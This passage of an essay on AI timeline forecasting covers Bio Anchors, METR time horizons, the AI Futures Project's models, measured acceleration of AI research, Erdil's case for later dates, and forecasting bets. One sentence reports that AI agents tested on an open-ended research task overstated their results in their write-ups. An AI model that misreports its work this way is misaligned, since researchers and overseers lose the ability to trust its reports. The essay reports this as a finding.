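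That lower threshold made short horizons more plausible. An AI programmer gets quick feedback on its code, and it may not need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person does. She therefore gave significant weight to a new anchor with a horizon of about one second, like that of a language model. Her earlier short-horizon anchor had averaged 32 seconds. She also expected growing investment and help from AI to speed up research, and deep learning had not stalled in the two years since her draft.

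Chinchilla, published the same year, implied a later forecast instead. It showed that the best amount of data grows in direct proportion to the number of parameters, whereas Cotra's formula had it growing more slowly. One commenter cited a ratio of about thirty data points per parameter, at which a model of her central size would need about fifteen times as much data as she had calculated. Another commenter found it perverse that a discovery that made good models cheaper to train moved her forecast later.

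The result follows from basing the model's size on the brain. With the size fixed, learning that large models should be trained on more data can only raise the estimate of training compute. If she had fixed a level of performance instead, the same discovery would have lowered the estimate. This is the clearest case where evidence of progress pushes the anchors' forecast later.

### One wrong input or an unfounded requirement

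Alexander blames mainly one input for the report's error. He credits Cotra with seeing that progress would come from scaling and that people could measure improvements in method as multiples of compute. His critic in the 2026 exchange replies that the compute requirement was always the hard part, and that getting the price of chips right does not help much if that requirement is arbitrary.

The blogger nostalgebraist argued early on that the model mainly repackaged an assumption that Moore's law would continue. As a secondary point, he noted that the forecast for algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses.

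Two years after the draft, Hobbhahn gave a more specific warning. He expected faster algorithmic progress, and he thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as the halving time of compute prices. In the two-stage calculation above, Cotra's forecast for physical compute gives 2047 with 1.3-fold algorithmic progress and 2033 with threefold progress. Someone who thought both rates equally likely would have put far more probability on the early 2030s than Cotra did, even with the same anchors.

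Learning the true compute requirement when AI arrives would not settle the matter, because Cotra's forecast covers such a wide range. About half of her probability lies between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP, or roughly 7–8% for each order of magnitude. Someone who knew nothing and spread their probability evenly over twenty orders of magnitude would give each one 5%. Even a result in the middle of her range would favour the anchors over ignorance by only about three to two.

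The date transformative AI arrives could be more informative if people agreed beforehand on the rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose it arrives in 2028, with physical compute still growing 3.6-fold a year. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, effective compute will be about 10³¹ FLOP. Cotra's median requirement will then have been about 10,000 times too high, which would support the critic. If algorithms have improved tenfold a year, effective compute will be a little over 10³⁵ FLOP, almost exactly her estimate, which would support Alexander.

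An experiment could narrow this down before 2028. A company could train models with GPT-3's methods and data at several scales, up to perhaps a hundred times GPT-3's compute, and measure how much more compute they need than current models to reach each level of ability. If that ratio were roughly constant, Alexander would have the single corrected input he needs. If it kept growing with scale, or if models trained with the old methods stopped improving, no single number could correct the forecast, and "the compute required with 2020 methods" might not have a definite value.

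## What measured AI abilities imply about the date

Some forecasters avoid the compute requirement altogether. They measure what AI systems can already do and extend the trend until it reaches the level they care about. The measure they use most is time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. (It is unrelated to the horizon length in Cotra's model.)

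### How METR measures time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Professionals with about five years' experience attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of completing it is

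1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵝ)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, h was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, which makes β about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about half a minute or less. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

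A model with a two-hour horizon still fails some tasks that a person can do in two hours. GPT-5 completed about a third of the tasks near its horizon on every attempt and failed another third on every attempt. METR also times people who have little context for the task, as a new employee would, and uses tasks that a computer can score. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judged the work as a whole.

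The 50% horizon has grown quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve in February 2026. When METR (2026) revised the measure in January 2026, the doubling time was 196.5 days since 2019 and 130.8 days from 2023 onwards. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results using a suite with much longer tasks. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year.

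The growth rate is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while treating the estimates of how long tasks take humans as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those estimates could make all the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Horizons are least certain for the newest models, because these models fail so few of the available tasks. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

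Each doubling of the time horizon also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rose with length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily for shorter and longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models had passed the 30-minute mark by the end of 2024, so the easy stretch can't explain why the horizon has grown so fast since then.

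### From a horizon to a date

Suppose the 50% horizon was 40 hours in November 2026. If it doubles every D months, the time until it reaches H hours is

D × log₂(H ÷ 40)

Nobody knows which H corresponds to human-level work, so the table shows results for four values, counting a working year as 2,000 hours. In the last column, the first doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

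| Threshold for the 50% horizon | Doubling every 6.5 months (average since 2019) | Doubling every 3.6 months (recent pace) | Accelerating from the recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | Start of 2028 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2027 |
| One working year | End of 2029 | Mid-2028 | Early 2028 |
| Ten working years | Late 2031 | Mid-2029 | Late 2028 |
| A hundred working years | Mid-2033 | Mid-2030 | Early 2029 |

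At the recent pace, making the task-length threshold ten times longer adds almost exactly a year to the forecast. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds about nine months if the 80% horizon is 5.5 times shorter than the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5.

On the accelerating curve, by contrast, the doubling times add up to a finite total, 3.6 ÷ 0.1 = 36 months, so the horizon passes every threshold, however long, by November 2029. In March 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a reason on her blog Planned Obsolescence to expect something like this. She thinks very few tasks are intrinsically a year long. Debugging one program takes an hour of continuous attention, while a year-long software project usually breaks into pieces that different people can do. An AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of any size, with some copies assigning work to others.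 She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

Growth could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, linked the fast trend to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies had been increasing their spending on it from a small base. The post predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of all compute. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026.

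Past data can't show which curve is right. METR found that an exponential fitted the models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but the curves in the last two columns of the table are almost identical at first. After a year, the accelerating curve gives a horizon 1.4 times as long as the other, a much smaller difference than the uncertainty in Opus 4.6's score. After thirty months, its horizon is about 400 times as long. By the time new data can distinguish the two curves, there may be little left to forecast.

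Choosing another measure doesn't remove the difficulty. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no scale of AI ability has the equal-sized units that the Celsius scale has. A trend that looks straight on one scale can bend upwards on another, so people may disagree about whether progress is accelerating only because they chose different scales.

### Three ways to set the threshold

The AI Futures Project at first used time horizon to decide how much effective compute its Automated Coder milestone would need. Its members came to see this as a weak point because they did not know which horizon to require, or whether any finite one would be right. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he required from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. With the four-month doubling time he was using, that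 change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

In August 2026 the project added two other methods, so that its model now has three:

- **Time horizon.** The forecasters extend METR's trend to the horizon they think an Automated Coder would have.
- **Coding speed-up.** They estimate how much faster AI makes software engineers at the leading AI companies, and extend that trend instead.
- **Revenue.** They relate the leading AI company's revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points. They then guess how much a company would be earning when it had just built an Automated Coder.

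Revenue is easy to observe but depends on much besides AI ability, including prices and the number of chips available to serve customers. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing tenfold a year for some time, became a larger part of the total.

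The project gives most weight to the speed-up method, and a simple version of it needs only three numbers. Let u be the present speed-up, so that u = 2 means engineers write software twice as fast with AI as without it. The method assumes that the gain, u − 1, doubles at a steady rate. If it doubles every d months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of U, the wait is

d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

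Kokotajlo's median inputs in August 2026 were u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20. They give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The threshold, U, matters less here than it does with time horizon. Raising it to 32, the figure in the project's full model, adds less than four months to the wait. The present speed-up, u, and its growth rate matter more, and both are hard to measure. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models did speed developers up, but that its randomised trials had become unreliable. The trials had found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With u = 1.2, the wait is 33 months.

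Surveys of Anthropic's own staff imply a shorter wait, of only about five months. The reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. METR (2026) considered an earlier Anthropic survey weak evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at estimating such effects. Kokotajlo's inputs are a compromise between sources that disagree widely.

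He was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, because he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results. The agreement is some evidence for that date, since the methods can fail in different ways. For instance, if engineers exaggerate how much AI helps them, that doesn't increase its revenue. But the methods are far from independent. One person chose all the inputs after watching the same few models succeed. Coding agents improved the METR scores, impressed the engineers and brought in much of the revenue. All three methods also use the same projection of effective compute, so a shortage of chips would make all three dates too early. Eli Lifland, another forecaster, looked at the simple model's results before choosing his own speed-up inputs.

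### AI that speeds up AI research

Three months later, a METR study of Anthropic, described in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), showed that the project's forecasters might share an error. For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, a small team examined Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

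The factor of two is uncertain, because the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check it.

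*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) offers another fit to the published scores, with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and then a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one. This matches the scores quite well. If it is right, part of the apparent doubling came from one unusually large model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that the public models alone could show a jump and no other change, but thinks the unreleased models rule that out. dprkay's version, in which the trend also steepens after the jump, would still fit.

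Faster progress on benchmarks may not extend to all of research. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of ability, but all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, in which the models had no external tools. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, and the models did badly on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

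Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project. They asked AI agents to invent a method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent training method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper on that method, but they could run experiments and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. One method is a small sample, but AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* came to a similar conclusion from two case studies. In both, the agents did the engineering, but the researchers whose questions they worked on rejected their answers.

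METR's finding and these failures are compatible. If AI does a share f of research work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast. A speed-up of 1.7 requires f to be 41%, and a speed-up of 20 requires 95%. AI that writes all the code but can't choose a worthwhile experiment could plausibly make research 1.7 times as fast without ever getting near 20 times.

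Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues nevertheless changed their forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of that much by November. They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the best human researchers without AI. They reached this date in several ways:

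| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extend the coding speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

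Most of these methods draw on data from one company, so their agreement has the same weakness as before. The last one also treats METR's estimate as exact. Suppose METR was four times as likely to report that estimate if the true speed-up was at least 1.7 as if it was lower. A forecaster who trusted the August model would then raise the probability of a speed-up that large from 4% to only about 14%, since odds of 1 to 24 become 4 to 24. If such a surprising report is instead a good reason to distrust the model, as the project could reply, then the model's February date deserves little weight. Lifland and colleagues do go on to ask what was wrong with the model. When they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May, the date was later.

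### How the short forecasts have done

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median forecast was already 2028 and that other authors' medians were later. He suggested treating the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

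The project grades the scenario by comparing its predictions with what has happened since. In April 2026 it put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the speed-up from AI was only 17% of the level predicted. Someone from the project replied that revenue, at least, had since overtaken the prediction. By August the estimate was 70–90%, depending on which measures were included and how they were averaged. In November, Lifland and colleagues compared METR's findings with the scenario and concluded that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of it. The speed-up had previously been the measure furthest behind, so the reversal probably reflects the difficulty of measuring it as much as any change in AI.

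Other forecasts have been both too low and too high. On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's figure in November, about a working week, is near the top of her January range and well below her March guess. She may have overcorrected, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then.

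Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled seeing reasonably good arguments for an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. A commenter in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, noted that its 80% horizon of 25 minutes was far below the fastest curve in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours by the end of the year. In 2026 Greenblatt instead expected too little progress. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

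From 2022 until early 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025 and to the end of 2029 by that August. In April 2026 he moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by November he expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. Lifland's forecasts moved further. At the start of 2026 he expected an Automated Coder in early 2032, but by the end of the year he expected the harder milestone in 2027.

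It is reasonable to change a forecast in both directions as news arrives, and Kokotajlo's changes mostly follow METR's measurements. But his median moved two years later and then two years earlier within about two years, so it is probably not accurate to within a year. The "2027" in the latest update will probably move again.

### The case for later dates without biology

The researcher Ege Erdil still expects full automation to take a long time. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel hosted in November 2026, he gave a median date of 2040. He also gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI would speed up its own development enough to become better than any human expert. His argument doesn't rely on comparisons with brains or evolution. He set out much of it in 2025 in two essays for Epoch AI, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* and, with Matthew Barnett,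 *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*.

Part of Erdil's argument is that computers are a bottleneck. AI researchers need them to test ideas, and the supply of computers does not grow just because the number of AI researchers does. He thinks computers and researchers are complements, so more of one is worth little without more of the other. In the simplest version, a share s of research time is spent waiting for experiments that no amount of intelligence can shorten, so the greatest possible speed-up is 1 ÷ s. If s is 25%, research can go at most four times as fast, however good the AI researchers become.

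People who expect a faster takeoff answer that better researchers would lower s by choosing more informative experiments and finding ways to run them with fewer resources. Nobody has measured how far s could fall. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. A twofold speed-up is compatible with a ceiling of four, so METR's main result doesn't refute Erdil, but a fivefold speed-up would refute the version of his argument that sets that ceiling.

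He also thinks that benchmarks exaggerate how close AI is to doing a job. Benchmarks include only tasks that people can specify and score, whereas most jobs also involve unclear instructions, long memories, other people and sometimes physical objects. Erdil and Barnett apply this to research, arguing that a scientist's work draws on so many skills that an AI able to do all of it could do most other jobs too. On this view, research is unlikely to be fully automated long before most other jobs.

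There is a good deal of recent evidence for the gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal tasks. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His numbers imply internal horizons of only about 12 and 9 minutes.

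Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* found a smaller difference. It estimated that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were a half or a third as long as those on METR's suite. Horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check were about 20 times as long as those on METR's suite, where the author had expected only four times. If those ratios still held in November, a model with a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of 800 hours on the easily checked tasks and perhaps 15 hours on the companies' tasks.

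The two estimates of the gap may differ because Naam uses an 80% success threshold. He discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. If a fifth of them were, a model that completed all the others would only just reach 80%, however short the tasks were. The internal horizon could therefore be very low even if the model did the feasible tasks well.

Even a large gap delays the date only modestly if it stays the same size. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace. Erdil's date of 2040 requires either that the gap keep widening or that AI barely improve at some parts of jobs while improving quickly at the rest. Naam says that the gap is growing every month. The Redwood author thought that the gap between METR's tasks and the companies' own did not seem to be growing rapidly. Whether the gap is growing matters more than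 its present size, but so far both sides have only a few months of data.

Shane Legg of DeepMind is much more optimistic about speed. In November 2026, Digg reported that he gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. By this he means AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do, which is a lower bar than the best human experts and much lower than full automation. These are the main forecasts from 2026 side by side:

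| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg, November | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Cotra, March | AI research with no need for humans | 10% in 2026, much likelier within three to five years |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | AGI | Median about three years away |
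| Erdil, November | AI better than any human expert, after rapid self-improvement | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Legg and Erdil could both be right, since they are forecasting different events. Erdil's disagreement with Lifland and colleagues is harder to explain by differing definitions, because their second forecast and his first concern roughly the same level of ability. They give it two or three times the probability he does, and by a date one year earlier.

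They should also expect different things over the next year or two:

| | If AI able to replace researchers is close | If Erdil is right |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI research | Keeps rising well past twice the old pace | Levels off as experiments run short of compute |
| Research projects without human help | AI soon matches methods it has never seen | AI does the engineering, and people still choose the questions |
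| Internal tasks at AI companies | Horizons catch up with those on benchmarks | Horizons fall further behind |
| Office jobs | Companies hand whole jobs to AI | AI takes over tasks, and most jobs remain |

Legg's forecast fits the left-hand column less closely, because AI could match a typical person without being able to replace a researcher. Longer time horizons and new benchmark records are compatible with both columns, so another year of them would do little to settle the argument.

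## Tests that could separate the forecasts in advance

Another benchmark record can't separate Erdil's forecast from the shorter ones, because an observation separates two forecasts only if the forecasters gave it different probabilities beforehand. The strength of the evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave the observation divided by the probability the other gave it.

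Suppose Ann gives a 10% chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2031, as Bio Anchors did, and Ben gives 50%. If it arrives, Ben will have given that outcome 5 times the probability Ann did (50 ÷ 10). If it doesn't, Ann will have given that outcome 1.8 times the probability Ben did (90 ÷ 50). Somebody who had thought their forecasts equally good would then favour Ben's with 83% confidence if AI arrived, or Ann's with 64% if it didn't. The base-2 logarithms of these ratios measure the evidence in bits, which can be added across independent observations. Arrival would provide 2.3 bits in Ben's favour, and non-arrival 0.85 bits in Ann's.

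Forecasters who expect AI later therefore gain slowly but can lose quickly. If Ann gives a 1% chance that AI arrives in a given year and Ben gives 10%, she gains 0.14 bits relative to him if the year passes without AI and loses 3.3 bits if AI arrives.

This calculation uses only the forecasters' probabilities, so anyone else who had said 50% would gain as much as Ben, whether they had guessed or had given most of the weight to Cotra's short-horizon anchor. Testing the reasoning requires a prediction that follows from it and that people who reached the same date by other routes would not make. The anchors yield one such prediction, the amount of compute that the first transformative model needs, but Cotra's range for it is too wide for a strong test.

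### Near-term predictions and fire alarms

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that a model good enough to calculate a median of 2050 for AI's arrival should also produce bold predictions about nearer years, so that forecasters can be tested long before AI arrives. His Open Philanthropy character replies that it gave a wide distribution, which doesn't require precise timing or detailed knowledge of the near future. The character also asks why Yudkowsky shouldn't have to make the same predictions, since his behaviour implies a median too. He answers that, as he has already admitted, his own probabilities are only intuitive.

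The character is right that a wide distribution over dates rules out little. But Cotra's model also included assumptions about spending, chip prices and algorithms throughout the 2020s, which people could check within a few years. Her forecast of spending on training runs was bold for its time, and it came much closer than the superforecasters' did. Her model therefore partly met Yudkowsky's demand where inputs were concerned. It didn't forecast what AI systems would be able to do in the meantime, the subject on which the two would have been most likely to disagree.

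He had made a similar demand of AI researchers a few years earlier. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) describes a conference panel on which most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. They suggested a robot that could put away the contents of a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a program needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50 to 60%, and within months a new method reached about 70%.

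Yudkowsky concluded that people who can't list what is impossible in two years have no model that could rule out AGI in ten. This conclusion seems hasty. A parent can be sure that a toddler won't be a surgeon in ten years without knowing which words the child will learn next month. But the parent's confidence comes from having seen many children grow up, and nobody has seen AGI develop.

The essay's title refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students alone in the room responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people obey fire alarms because an alarm makes it socially safe to leave, even though smoke under a door is better evidence of fire. He expects no equivalent for AGI, since people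 will be able to dispute every sign of AGI until it exists.

One reason is a selection effect, since the impressive tasks that computers master first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned much more about how far narrow techniques could go in chess than about progress towards AGI.

A milestone is much weaker evidence that AGI is near if there is an easy shortcut to it. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone has an 80% chance of being reached this decade if AGI is near and a 20% chance if it is far away. Reaching it would then seem to favor near AGI by 4 to 1. If an easy shortcut raises the 20% to 70%, the true ratio is only 8 to 7. A good test is therefore one where people have looked hard for shortcuts beforehand.

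Yudkowsky's essay allows for weaker evidence. He wrote that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, had changed his own views significantly because its methods looked fairly general. He rules out only a sign that settles the timing and that everyone accepts, and a ratio of 2 or 3 to 1 is too weak to be such a sign.

### Bets

People who bet on a forecast have to agree in advance on what will count as a result. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records predictions that Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky made in November 2021 about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. They estimated the probability that an AI built before the contest would be able to win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits and other conditions of an existing challenge for AI systems. Christiano's estimate was 8%. Yudkowsky's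 was at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. A gold medal would give Yudkowsky one bit of credibility, because his 16% probability was twice Christiano's 8%. Four years without one would give Christiano about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% probability of that outcome was only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano had expected lesser medals to be easier, and he wrote that a silver or bronze would give Yudkowsky no credit.

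In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the conditions: two exam sessions of four and a half hours each, no tools or internet access, and proofs written in ordinary language. A public prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

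The terms were less exact than they had looked. Early in the exchange, both men had mentioned the end of 2025 as the deadline, but Christiano later clarified on the page for the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had meant an AI built before the olympiad. The original challenge also required developers to release their AI publicly before the contest, a condition Yudkowsky had set aside because it had nothing to do with ability.

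Yudkowsky won, but he too had thought a gold medal unlikely. A commenter on Christiano's post who gave it a 30% chance scored 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky, a margin almost as large as Yudkowsky's over Christiano.

Christiano had also said how a gold medal would change his other views. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, which doubles the odds. He would raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a sudden jump to vastly more capable AI, from 30% to 50%. Because he thought a gold medal was unlikely, he would have learned almost nothing if nobody won one. To be consistent, he would have had to lower the 25% only to about 24%.

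The bet bore on the date in this way, but it came out of an argument about the speed of progress. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly in areas that attract a lot of money and talent, while Yudkowsky expected more abrupt changes. Two people can disagree about this and still have the same median date. Before they settled on the olympiad, Yudkowsky had named events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, including the world economy doubling in four years at some point before AI ends the world. Yudkowsky could collect on a bet against such an event only just before the end. They looked for an event to which Yudkowsky, rather than Christiano, gave a very low probability, but found none that would resolve in time.

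The olympiad was a poor test even of whether AI progress is smooth. Christiano pointed out that companies had invested little in automated theorem-proving and that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, so a surprise there would be weak evidence against his general view.

Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan has simpler terms. Caplan explains in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he paid Yudkowsky $100 in 2017 and will get back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then. He paid first because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended.

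Alexander read this as even odds on 2030, which is correct only if money now is worth the same as money later. If the real interest rate is r and the probability of doom is p, the bet is fair to Yudkowsky when

100 × (1 + r)¹³ = 200 × (1 − p)

With no interest, p is 50%. It falls to 35% at 2% a year and to zero at 5.5%. Caplan considers the wager mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. Yudkowsky's motives also make the price hard to interpret, because he asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to keep the world intact by exploiting Caplan's record of winning bets. Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Greg Colburn later took the same side as Yudkowsky, for $250.

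The bet's more basic flaw as a test of timelines is that it combines when AGI arrives with whether AGI kills everyone. If AGI arrives in 2028 and people survive it, Caplan will collect his $200 even though Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI early.

### Three forecasters and one scenario

Instead of betting, forecasters can look for observations that would change their minds. In *AI Timelines* (2023), Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil spent three hours on this in a written conversation moderated by Oliver Habryka. They started by forecasting when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote in 2023. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

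Kokotajlo and Cotra agreed on most things but couldn't resolve their remaining disagreement. Cotra found the future he expected plausible but gave it a probability of about 25%, compared with his 50%. She attributed this difference to about one bit of evidence that one of them could see and the other couldn't. She thought people could easily find one bit of evidence somewhere, and that it was hard to argue about whether it was really there.

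The forecasts differed partly in how they allowed for delays. Kokotajlo thought people underestimate how long things take when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a measured trend, so he would add about three years to his date. Erdil preferred to multiply the whole estimated wait by some factor. He also gave only a 50% chance that a compute-based model like Davidson's contained most of what mattered. If it did, he would roughly agree with Cotra. If it didn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI and would expect a much longer wait.

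Erdil and Cotra both cared about transfer, the ability to use what one has learned in a very different situation. Humans evolved to hunt on the savannah but can run companies, and neither Erdil nor Cotra expected AI to match that within a few years. Cotra proposed testing whether an AI trained only on other kinds of video game could become decent at a first-person shooter after an hour of play. Erdil said that if this happened in 2025, he would move substantially towards the others' view. Cotra would have moved towards Kokotajlo's dates, but Kokotajlo didn't think AI needed this ability to speed up AI research.

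Kokotajlo then wrote a scenario in six stages. For each stage, each forecaster estimated the chance of AGI by 2027 if events had followed the scenario up to that point.

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scenario starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model that can also use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: a popular assistant that works on tasks unattended | 65% | 37% | 12% |
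| Early 2025: a larger model that plays some games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: millions treat it as a coworker, and AI researchers are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does basically all the work of research at its company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
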